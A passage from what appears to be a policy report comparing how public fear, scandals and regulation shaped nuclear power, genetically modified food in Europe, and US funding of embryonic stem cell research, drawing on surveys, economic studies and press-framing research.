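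Gamson and Modigliani treated news coverage and public opinion as parallel systems that influence each other, rather than coverage as simply the cause of changes in opinion. They thought coverage helped explain both the decline in support for nuclear power before Three Mile Island and the rebound after publicity about the accident had died down.

Much of this opinion was also weak. De Kirby and Nordhaus concluded that most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks about it. In one 2012 survey, people chose "unsure" more than twice as often as any other answer. In another, more than half thought that nuclear energy was at least a moderate cause of climate change, although operating reactors emit no greenhouse gases. Simply mentioning that reactors generate electricity raises support. After Three Mile Island, when nuclear power was constantly in the news, about a third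 of people still chose "haven't made up their mind yet" when a poll offered that option.

Vivid events easily change weak opinions, which helps explain the sudden drops in support, but these opinions drift back just as easily. They also give organized groups more room to decide what happens. A 20-point fall in a poll affects whether reactors are built or cancelled only if politicians, utilities or campaigners act on it.

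### Did fear stop the building?

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) make the boldest case that Three Mile Island halted the growth of the US nuclear industry by turning the public against it. They argue that the country had been on its way to 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. They estimate that if nuclear power had displaced fossil fuels, the country could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths and $14 trillion in health costs.

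Reactor orders make that future look very unlikely. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported that American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011) found in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* that about 40% of all reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

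Koomey and Hultman think that economics did most of the damage:

- Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed to around 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times. By 1975 they had 35%.
- Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that takes a decade to earn anything.
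- Companies had rushed into bigger reactors before learning from smaller ones, and began building some with only a tenth of the design finished.
- From 1978, new competition in electricity markets made investors, rather than customers, bear the risk that a plant would run over budget.

They accept that the rules adopted after the accident raised costs and delayed plants already under construction, and that regulators may sometimes have gone too far. But costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, later added that the industry worldwide also had serious economic problems before Fukushima, which a disaster could easily hide.

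This is strong evidence against blaming the accident, but weaker evidence against blaming fear. Regulation and protest had been increasing for years before 1979. Average building time rose from about seven years in 1970 to twelve around the end of the decade, which *Time* attributed to safety and environmental concerns. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants (2020)* found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not, and treats this as suggestive evidence that local opposition affected costs. According to *Energy Realpolitik (2008)*, licensing became so slow and unpredictable that it caused large overruns by itself.

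Evidence from outside the United States also makes accidents seem more important. In *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Makarin, Qian and Wang treated the disaster as a natural experiment, since nobody chose its timing. The number of nuclear plants grew more slowly worldwide afterwards, mainly because construction took longer in democracies, and the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. *The Unseen Fallout (2024)*, a blog post on a later version of the paper, says that fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used Chernobyl to lobby against new plants. That partly supports Andrew Ng's complaint about oil companies, though it also means that public fear would not have been enough without lobbying by a well-funded rival.

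Fear and the rules it encouraged probably made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, at a time when utilities had already stopped wanting them. No one knows how many of the later cancellations were due to regulation, and Koomey and Hultman doubt that anyone will ever be able to divide the blame exactly.

### What the rules achieved

Some of the cost went toward real improvements. After Three Mile Island, American regulators tightened operator training, required better instruments in control rooms, expanded emergency planning and placed more full-time inspectors at plants. The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect members and spread lessons from near misses. Chernobyl led to a similar association for operators worldwide and an international convention on nuclear safety. After Fukushima, American plants had to add backup equipment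 for a long loss of power, and Japan moved safety regulation out of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy.

The number of accidents these changes prevented is hard to estimate because serious accidents were already rare, but plants did become more productive. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Public opinion has changed so has nuclear power*, the typical American reactor produced a little over 60% of its potential output before 1979 and about 90% by the 2000s. This measures reliability rather than safety, and better management may explain much of the increase, but it counts against the idea that stricter rules severely hampered the plants already running.

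Gains made after an accident can also fade with time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a period of more regulation and firmer enforcement that ended when a Republican Congress targeted it in the 1990s.

Rules that obstruct new plants may make a country's reactors less safe on average. Makarin, Qian and Wang found that the slowdown in construction after Chernobyl kept older and less safe plants running for longer. The same fear can lead to requirements to improve existing reactors and to barriers to building new ones, but these have opposite effects on the age of the reactors in operation.

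### Phase-outs in Italy and Germany

Italy reacted quickly to Chernobyl. In a referendum in November 1987, almost 80% voted to repeal three provisions that helped the nuclear industry, such as payments to towns that hosted plants. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs (2017)* points out that none of the questions was about whether to close the reactors. Politicians still took the result as a reason to end a programme already in difficulty.

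Germany took much longer and changed direction several times. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with power companies in 2000 to retire reactors as they aged, and made the plan law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident months later, Merkel reversed course, closing eight of the 17 reactors and ordering the rest to close by the end of 2022. An energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 2023. Fukushima hastened the phase-out, but Germany had first legislated for it nine years earlier, after decades of opposition to nuclear power and the rise of the Greens, who were committed to closing the plants.

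The most widely cited estimate of the cost comes from a 2019 paper by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, who used records of hourly electricity production to model what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 additional annual deaths caused by air pollution. Even generous estimates of the savings from avoided accidents and waste were far smaller.

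Those figures depend on several assumptions. Most of the $12 billion is the value placed on lost lives, which economists set in different ways, and the deaths were estimated with a pollution model rather than counted. The comparison also assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power without the phase-out. Supporters of the phase-out dispute this, because they see the closures and the growth of renewables as parts of one political bargain.

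Others object to this kind of accounting. At the National Academies workshop, Kirsty Gogan, an energy consultant, raised the health damage from the extra coal burned after Fukushima. Andy Stirling replied that such calculations are so uncertain that radically different conclusions can be equally legitimate. Pierre-Benoit Joly said that deaths should not be the only measure, given how long soil around Fukushima will stay contaminated. These are good reasons to distrust a precise total, but they are less convincing as a defence of closing working reactors before coal plants, since even Sheila Jasanoff, who shared many of Stirling's doubts about the numbers, agreed that coal harms more people than nuclear power does.

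### Governments change course

By 2023, several governments had begun to reconsider their move away from nuclear power. The National Academies noted renewed interest in France, restarts in Japan, extended operation of Belgian reactors and a South Korean president who promised to reverse a phase-out. They attributed most of this shift to the energy crisis and doubted that the shift would last. Belgium went further in 2025 and repealed its phase-out law. Germany, however, has not reopened its plants, and Taiwan shut its last reactor in 2025.

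In the United States, President Trump has issued four executive orders to expand nuclear power, and a 2025 law kept many of the industry's tax incentives. AI's demand for electricity has also given the industry customers who urgently want more power and can pay for it, which it had lacked since the 1970s. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have backed a large expansion of nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart.

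Public support for nuclear power was rising before the boom in data centres, so AI did not start the recovery. When the Pew Research Center asked supporters for their main reason, the most common answer, given by 40%, was that nuclear power is clean or low in carbon. Data centres may now be adding to that support. In ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), 70% wanted to require data centres to run on clean energy, with nuclear power named as one of the options.

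Americans are more willing to have a nuclear plant near them than the AI data centres that reactors would power. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that seven in ten would oppose a data centre near them, compared with 53% who would oppose a nuclear plant.

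## Genetically modified food, food scandals and European regulation

GM food has never caused a disaster comparable to the three serious accidents that opponents of nuclear power could point to. Yet much of Europe turned against it in the late 1990s, while American farmers planted GM crops on a huge scale. A popular explanation is mad cow disease, a scandal unrelated to gene technology that led people to doubt officials who called food safe. If this is right, GM food is the closest historical case of a technology inheriting stigma from an unrelated scandal.

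### A moratorium by scientists

The scientists developing gene technology were the first to raise the alarm about it. In 1972 the American biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from two viruses and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dropped that step for fear that the altered bacteria might spread to people, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018). In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer.

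The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. The guidelines were voluntary, but in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made a version of them compulsory for the researchers it funded. Some people now propose Asilomar as a model for AI, though the meeting dealt with laboratory accidents and not with products that companies might later sell.

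The United States and Europe went on to regulate those products differently. American regulators decided that existing laws on food and pesticides could cover GM crops. The European Community adopted a separate law in 1990 for all genetically modified organisms, whatever the modification did. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a workshop at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as part of a larger reversal, because the United States had generally been stricter than Europe on health and environmental risks in the 1960s and 1970s.

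The public was still fairly relaxed about GM food in the mid-1990s. Mohorčich cites support of up to 73% in the United States in 1995. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999, one of the fastest early adoptions of any technology.

### The case for blaming mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. For years the British government insisted that it could not harm people who ate beef. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the press. In March 1996 the government admitted that it could not rule out a link with a new and fatal brain disease in young people. By about 2005 the human form of BSE had killed 137 people in Britain, according to *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety*, the introduction to a book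 edited by Christopher Ansell and David Vogel. The University of Guelph's *Food Safety Concerns Affect Consumer Confidence* (2014) describes mistrust of governments as the crisis's most enduring effect in Europe.

The first American GM soybeans reached Europe in the autumn of 1996, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary beans. Officials were again assuring people that an ingredient they could not see was safe. "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry," a woman in north London told researchers that year.

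The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* reports the view of Julia Moore, a policy scholar at the Wilson Center, that much of Europe's resistance to genetically modified (GM) food came from a loss of confidence in science after "events that have no direct link to genetic engineering". A study of British students suggests how this might work. In Goddard's *Homophobia and mad cows*, the psychologist who ran the study said that people trust a source on food mainly if it has been right before. The government had been wrong about BSE for almost ten years, so people would probably doubt whatever it said next, and the psychologist expected more concern about GM food as a result.

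The best data come from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reports on the survey's interviews with 16,082 people in the autumn of 1999. Respondents judged whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. They strongly favoured genetic tests and GM medicines, were neutral about GM crops, and opposed GM food.

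The public worried more about GM food than GM crops, even though environmental campaigners mostly attacked the crops. This is perhaps the best evidence for the BSE explanation, since a food scandal would be expected to make people worry about what they eat. Gaskell thought that hostility to GM food "may be" due to BSE and other food scares, but this is an interpretation, since the survey did not ask people whether BSE had changed their minds.

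### Does the pattern of opinion fit?

Between 1996 and 1999, opponents of GM food rose from 20% to 24% of all Europeans interviewed. Supporters, including those who accepted some risk, fell from 32% to 21%, and people with no clear position rose from 48% to 55%. Europeans were therefore losing confidence in GM food more than they were joining the opposition. Gaskell's most quoted result, that opponents rose from 39% to 53%, covers only the "decided public", people who answered all four questions in one of three common patterns.

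National figures are a harder test for the BSE explanation. Britain had far more infected cattle than any other country and nearly all of the human deaths, so opposition should have been strongest there. Mohorčich gives these figures for the decided public:

| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | +30 |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | +25 |
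| United Kingdom | 33% | 53% | +20 |
| France | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | +1 |

The first of these surveys took place about half a year after the British government's reversal. Austria, which had found no cases of BSE, was twice as hostile to GM food as Britain. Even in 1999, British opposition only matched the European average. Two British supermarket chains had introduced clearly labelled purée from GM tomatoes in February 1996, and shoppers kept buying it for about two years after the BSE announcement.

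Greece had the largest rise in opposition, which Gaskell attributed to an intensive national campaign and supermarket boycotts. Belgium's rise came during its own scandal over dioxin in animal feed. That could support a broader claim about food scandals, but it also makes BSE one cause among several. BSE also reached much of Europe late. *More than a Food Fight*, Moore's own article in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the crisis on the Continent to late 2000, a year after the survey that found majority opposition.

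For *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) ran group discussions in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and found no evidence that people rejected GM food because they were ignorant or expected life without risk. Brian Wynne, quoted in Inf'OGM's *Perceptions publiques des OGM* (2002), said the conflict came from how institutions handled such questions, not from the technology.

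*Public views on GMOs* (2001), Claire Marris's article about the study, lists the BSE explanation among the myths that policymakers believed. People in the groups mentioned BSE as a typical example of how officials behave, not as the moment when they stopped trusting them. On this view, a government could not have restored trust just by handling GM food openly and waiting for memories of BSE to fade.

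BSE probably made Europeans more suspicious of GM food, because it gave them a vivid and recent reason to distrust the same ministries. The lesson they carried over was about institutions, and there is little sign that they thought GM food itself resembled infected beef. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody interviewed the same people before and after March 1996, and opposition varied between countries in ways that BSE can't explain.

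### Other reasons for Europe's resistance

European shoppers had little to gain from the first GM foods, because most of the crops saved farmers money or labour without making food noticeably cheaper or tastier. In Gaskell's data, people accepted risk when a use of biotechnology seemed valuable, as with medicines, and objected when it did not. This also suggests that BSE had not destroyed Europeans' faith in science generally. In 2010, 53% still expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next 20 years and only 20% expected harm, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*.

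But American shoppers gained little from GM food either. Timing may explain part of the difference. American regulators had argued about GM food for years and settled on an approach by the time people were eating it, whereas imports reached Europe while governments were still disputing the rules and many people had barely heard of the technology. Trust may explain more. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* cites earlier research on a "trust gap", in which acceptance depends on how far people trust scientists, officials and manufacturers compared with environmental groups.

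Supermarkets had a large and fairly direct effect. Iceland, a small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* describes how Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Safeway and Tesco followed after campaigning by Friends of the Earth. Gaskell thought the supermarkets were protecting their market share more than responding to a danger. Shoppers in his discussion groups concluded that they had been eating unsafe food for years and nobody had told them.

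Pressure on buyers worked in the United States too, even without much public alarm. Restaurant chains told American farmers they were nervous about campaigns against GM chips, and the GM potato disappeared. GM soya and maize survived because people mostly eat them as oil, starch and syrup, or feed them to animals.

### Frankenfood and the potato experiment

The word "Frankenfood" presented GM food as the product of arrogant scientists tampering with life and, to anyone who remembered the Frankenstein films, implied that it should be destroyed. *Why Frankenstein is a Stigma Among Scientists* (Nagy, Wylie and colleagues, 2017) argues that the story gives people a ready-made way of imagining any science that seems to create or imitate life, including cloning and AI. If so, GM food's bad reputation came partly from fiction.

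The "Frankenfood" image can't explain why Europe and America responded differently to GM food, because Americans had it too and mostly ignored it. Paul Lewis, an American professor of English, coined the word in a letter to the *New York Times* in 1992, four years before the British announcement on BSE. It may have caught on in Britain because newspapers there were campaigning against GM food, or because the public had recently learned that ordinary food could kill.

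British coverage of GM food was most intense in February 1999, during a dispute over the biochemist Arpad Pusztai. In August 1998, Pusztai had said on television that GM potatoes damaged the organs and immune systems of rats. His employer, the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, suspended him and later made him retire. Times Higher Education's *Science by press release* (1999) describes a week of hostile headlines after a group of scientists came to his defence. The coverage was heavy enough that Parliament's science office published a survey of it, Durant and Lindsey's *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (2000).

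The Royal Society reviewed the experiments that June and found them too flawed to support any conclusion. No shop had sold the potatoes. The affair was still a good example of a signal event, because a scientist losing his job after giving a warning looked like evidence of a cover-up, regardless of the experiments' results. It may well have increased opposition before that autumn's Eurobarometer, but it did not start it, since Iceland had made its announcement and European approvals had begun to stall before most of the public had heard of Pusztai.

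### The halt on approvals

The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM products in 1998, although no European law imposed a moratorium on GM food. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients through the food chain. Their opposition was enough to prevent new approvals until May 2004.

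The EU used the time to write new law. Its 2001 directive requires pre-market approval for every GM organism. Companies must assess the risks to health and the environment before release and continue monitoring afterwards. Rules adopted in 2003 added requirements for labelling and traceability. The United States and other exporters complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals without good reason and that several EU countries had banned products without a proper risk assessment. The WTO did not decide whether GM food was safe.

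Lifting the halt changed little for EU farmers, who still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban growing approved GM crops for reasons other than safety. But Europe imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, so shoppers eat meat from animals raised on it, and the meat is rarely labelled to show this.

### How firm is the opposition?

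Some people reject GM food whatever its benefits. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, surveyed about 860 Americans and found that 64% opposed it. Of these opponents, 71%, or 45% of the whole sample, agreed that GM food should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other respondents, especially by the thought of eating GM food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers controlled for people's views of the risks and benefits.

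If that result is right, better safety evidence would not change many minds. But people may tick a box marked "no matter what" without meaning it literally, and Royzman and colleagues (2020) argued that most opponents do care about consequences and simply think GM food is unsafe and not very useful. Britons also seemed less committed when a survey offered them a middle position. Ipsos' *GM Food*, a poll taken just after a national debate on GM crops in 2003, found that 36% were opposed, 13% were in favour and 39% were neither. In the same poll, 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, yet 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries.

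American food companies fought compulsory labels on genetically modified food for years, fearing that shoppers would read them as warnings. Vermont introduced them anyway in July 2016, weeks before a national law overrode the state's. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. Opposition fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the national trend. They suggested that labels give people a sense of control, and lack of control is one of the things that make people dread a hazard.

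This is better evidence than most on the subject, because comparing Vermont with other states removes the effect of national news. But Vermont is a single small state whose residents had been unusually hostile to GM food, and the national and Vermont data came from different surveys. Mohorčich notes that people who live where labels are compulsory tend to be more critical of GM food. That is compatible with the Vermont finding, since a suspicious public is more likely to demand labels.

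Among Americans who gave an opinion, the share who thought GM food was generally safe to eat hardly changed between two Pew Research Center surveys, from 39% in 2014 to 42% in 2019–20. Writers often cite the surveys as a sign of growing distrust because the share of all respondents who called it safe fell from 37% to 27%. But the share who called it unsafe also fell, from 57% to 38%. Both shares fell after the answer options changed. The first survey had no "don't know" answer, while the second included an option for people who did not know enough, which 33% chose.

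In Europe, the apparent change is in the opposite direction. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports that worry about GM ingredients was 63% in 2005 and 66% in 2010, but 27% in 2019. In the earlier surveys, interviewers asked people how worried they were about each risk. In 2019, people picked their main concerns from a list, which produces lower figures for everything on it. The rankings are easier to compare, and they changed very little. GM ingredients came seventh of 14 risks in 2005, sixth of 17 in 2010 and eighth of 15 in 2019.

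### What precaution cost

Estimates of the harm from delay are large, and some are shaky. The most emotive estimates concern Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A because deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay over the previous decade. They assumed the rice was ready for farmers in the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, blamed the delay mainly on breeders' difficulty in producing a version that yielded as well as existing rice. As with American reactors, opposition was not the project's only problem.

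Europe's caution may also have spread, through social amplification, to countries that had more to lose and no vote in the EU. Mohorčich describes how poor countries that depended on farm exports avoided GM crops for fear of losing European customers. Others reasoned that if Europeans thought the food was unsafe, something must be wrong with it.

The cost to companies is better documented. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, write that getting a GM crop through EU approval often costs several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford. The rules that opponents of GM food won therefore helped to keep small competitors out, even though many of those opponents had objected to corporate control of farming.

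There is a fair case for the halt, given what officials knew in 1998. They had just watched a government treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, and people had died. GM plants can spread their genes and may be impossible to recall, while Europeans had plenty of food and could wait. Some worries also proved reasonable. Crops that tolerate weedkiller encouraged farmers to rely on the same chemicals year after year, and weeds became resistant.

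Keeping the same rules for two more decades is harder to defend. Aerni (2019), in *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the Commission's version of the precautionary principle requires officials to weigh the disadvantages of doing nothing and to revise rules as evidence comes in. The EU spent hundreds of millions of euros on research that found GM crops carry risks much like those of ordinary farming, then left its approach largely unchanged. Aerni is a committed critic of the rules, but this objection relies on the EU's own standard.

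Aerni also gives a small example of officials encouraging the spread of a stigma. In 2018, a Swiss government ethics committee published a report on precaution with Pandora's box on the cover. Its pictures showed genetic engineering alongside nuclear plants, toxic waste and oil spills, and contrasted these with happy farmers in a healthy landscape.

### New rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing created further difficulties for the 2001 directive. Tools such as CRISPR can make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's own DNA, often one that could have arisen naturally. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that these plants counted as genetically modified. Plants bred with radiation, an older and much cruder method that mutates DNA at random, remained exempt.

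The EU changed course in June 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories:

- **Category 1** covers plants that could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding, subject to limits on the number and size of the changes. Once officials have verified this, the plants escape the GM rules.
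- **Category 2** covers the rest, including any plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or to produce a known insecticide. These still need authorization as GM organisms.

Plants with DNA from species they could not breed with stay under the old law. The European Commission says the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules cover all gene-edited plants.

Public opinion may have made the reform possible, but the public does not seem to have demanded it. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), a legal analysis, says that very few European consumers now fear GM food and that they almost never encounter it. It credits the reform more to policymakers, who began to talk about sustainability and about falling behind other countries. They kept the unpopular GM category but removed some new plants from its legal definition, rather than trying to persuade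 Europeans that GM crops are safe.

Opponents have not accepted the distinction. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reported a complaint that Parliament had abolished minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector. Robinson and Antoniou (2026) argue in their *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* that the criteria for category 1 are inadequate by themselves.

Labelling may cause the most trouble. Bags of category 1 seed must be labelled, but food made from the plants need not be, partly because no laboratory test can reliably tell an edited plant from a natural mutant. When researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizens' jury in 2024, labelling divided the jurors most, though they eventually agreed that ingredient lists should mention gene editing. If the Vermont result holds in Europe, leaving the label off could make people more suspicious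 of these foods, particularly those who first learn from a newspaper that they have been eating them.

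## Embryonic stem cells and the dispute over research funding

Opponents of embryonic stem cell research objected to it even when it went as planned, because it destroyed human embryos. People who fear nuclear reactors or GM food mostly fear that something will go wrong. Some also reject GM food on moral grounds, but those objections are hard to separate from doubts about its safety. Early stem cell research took place in laboratory dishes and posed no risk to patients or the public, but Americans still fought over it for years.

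### Why embryos were the issue

Embryonic stem cells can turn into almost any type of cell in the body. Scientists hope to use them to replace cells lost to conditions such as diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Researchers obtain them from inside an embryo about five days after fertilization, when it is a hollow ball of roughly 100 cells. Removing the cells destroys the embryo, but they go on dividing in the laboratory and form a self-renewing supply called a cell line. American scientists produced the first human lines in 1998, using embryos that couples had donated after fertility treatment.

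Anyone who thinks an embryo has the same right to life as a child will see destroying embryos for research as killing one person to help others. Neither safer laboratories nor a successful treatment would remove that objection. Bush (2001) said in a presidential radio address, "Even the most noble ends do not justify any means." Supporters of the research reply that a ball of cells cannot feel or want anything, and that clinics would otherwise throw many of these embryos away.

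In August 2001, 36% of Americans wanted embryos to have the same protection as other human lives, and 60% chose an answer stressing that an embryo cannot develop on its own, according to Gallup's *Stem Cell Research*. That month, 55% supported government funding for research on embryos that clinics would otherwise discard, 46% for research on embryos created for research, and 28% for research on cloned embryos. Since all three kinds of research destroy the embryo, many people evidently also disliked making an embryo in order to use it, and disliked cloning even more.

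### Abortion, cloning and the press

The most familiar way to frame the funding debate was as part of the dispute over abortion. In *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos*, a statement from the anti-abortion National Right to Life Committee, an official mourned "those children that were killed" to produce the existing cell lines. Supporters of the research also framed the debate around abortion, from the opposing side. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem Cell Wars* quotes a July 2001 *Newsweek* cover that reduced the issue to "medical progress versus pro-life politics".

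However, most people did not base their opinion of embryonic stem cell research solely on their opinion of abortion. Gallup's *Stem Cell Veto Contrary to Public Opinion* reports that in 2006, 43% of Americans called abortion morally acceptable and 61% said the same of embryonic stem cell research, so at least 18% accepted the research but not abortion.

Stem cell research was also framed in terms of cloning, which had a technical basis, since scientists hoped to clone a patient's cells into an embryo and extract stem cells that the patient's body would not reject. But the word also made people think of cloned babies, which 86% of Americans in a 2003 Gallup poll wanted to be illegal. *Misreporting Stem Cell Research*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, complained that this fear had spread to stem cells. It cited the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet's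 finding that 30% of stem cell coverage in 2002 was in the context of cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society, which is wary of human genetic technology, had nearly the opposite complaint, that reporters ignored the real links between cloning for research and cloning to produce a child.

Support was 27 points lower for using cloned embryos than for using discarded ones. This suggests that cloning's bad reputation carried over, but mainly to research that involved cloning, which comes close to inherited stigma.

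Nisbet, Dominique Brossard and Adrianne Kroepsch published the best-known study of the press coverage in 2003. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, summarized its results and compared them with coverage of GM crops. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran 76 articles on stem cell research in 2000 and nearly 500 in 2001, before the attacks of 11 September drew attention elsewhere. The researchers scored each article 0 if a frame was absent, 1 if it was present and 2 if it dominated the story or appeared at the start. The averages show how differently the same two papers treated the two technologies:

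| Frame | Stem cells in 2001 | GM crops, highest average for any period from 1980 to 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Political strategy and conflict | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| Policy background | 0.70 | 1.48 |
| Ethics and morality | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Scientific background | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| New research | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Markets and economics | 0.12 | 1.21 |

Nisbet and Huge argue that American agencies settled most questions about GM crops quietly, and science and business reporters covered them. The stem cell decision fell to the White House and Congress, so political reporters took over, and they were more interested in who was winning. The coverage and the political conflict probably intensified each other. Reporters made the conflict prominent, but it was real, because a new president had to choose between scientists and anti-abortion voters.

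Rachul, Zarzeczny and colleagues (2010), in *Stem Cell Research in the News*, examined 1,811 articles from the *New York Times*, *The Times* of London and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. Although the dispute was a moral one, all three newspapers gave more attention to law and politics than to ethics.

The effect on readers seems to have been limited. In an experiment in *Beliefs about science and news frames in audience evaluations*, framing changed how ethical people thought the research was, but not how credible or useful they found it. Participants who read about a political conflict rated the ethics of embryonic and adult stem cell research very differently, while those who read about scientific progress rated them alike. Bush also had trouble steering opinion. *President's power to frame stem cell views limited* (2010) tested the idea that views pass from the president through the news to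 the public, and found that it did not hold.

### A limit on public money

Congress had already barred federal money from research that destroys embryos, in a 1996 law known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment. The law did not settle whether the government could fund work on cells that someone else had extracted. The Clinton administration decided that it could, but left office before awarding any grants.

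On 9 August 2001, Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines but not on any created later. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), he explained that for the existing lines "the life and death decision has already been made", whereas funding work on new ones might encourage the destruction of more embryos. A White House statement five years later, archived by the American Presidency Project, correctly called him the first president to fund this research, but the funding covered fewer lines than he had suggested. He had counted more than 60, but the Center for American Progress reported in 2004 that only 17 were ready to send to scientists.

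The policy did not prohibit any research. Companies, charities and states could pay for whatever local law allowed, and a Harvard team used private money to produce 17 new embryonic stem cell lines by early 2004. That November, 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion to stem cell research over ten years and set up a state agency to distribute it. Voters added $5.5 billion in 2020. Jensen (2026), in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*, reports that the agency was still choosing which clinical trials to support in September 2026.

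In 2006 and 2007, Bush vetoed bills to widen federal funding. President Obama removed the 2001 limit in March 2009, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to approve newer cell lines made from embryos left over from fertility treatment. Federal money still could not pay for extracting the cells. Those rules remained in force through 2025.

In January 2026, NIH stopped funding research on fetal tissue from elective abortions and, a day later, paused approval of new embryonic cell lines. The 503 lines it had already approved remained available to researchers (NIH 2026). NIH gave scientific reasons for the pause, saying that few laboratories were submitting new lines and that scientists can now reprogram adult cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones. In the announcement, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spoke of "practices becoming obsolete"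 (NIH 2026), whereas Bush had spoken of a moral line. NIH took public comments until April and appears not to have announced a decision since.

Scientists dispute the claim that embryonic cells are becoming obsolete. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research believes reprogrammed cells cannot fully replace embryonic ones. The society points to late-stage trials of treatments for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. *Stem Cell-Derived, Fully Differentiated Islets for Type 1 Diabetes* describes a small company-funded trial in which ten of 12 patients no longer needed insulin a year after receiving cells grown from stem cells.

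The society also argues that new federal restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed". This is a strong objection if the aim is to save embryos, since private funders can still pay for research that destroys them. It is weaker against people who mainly want the government to have no part in something they consider killing, because a limit on public money achieves that even if the research continues elsewhere.

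### Britain's 14-day limit

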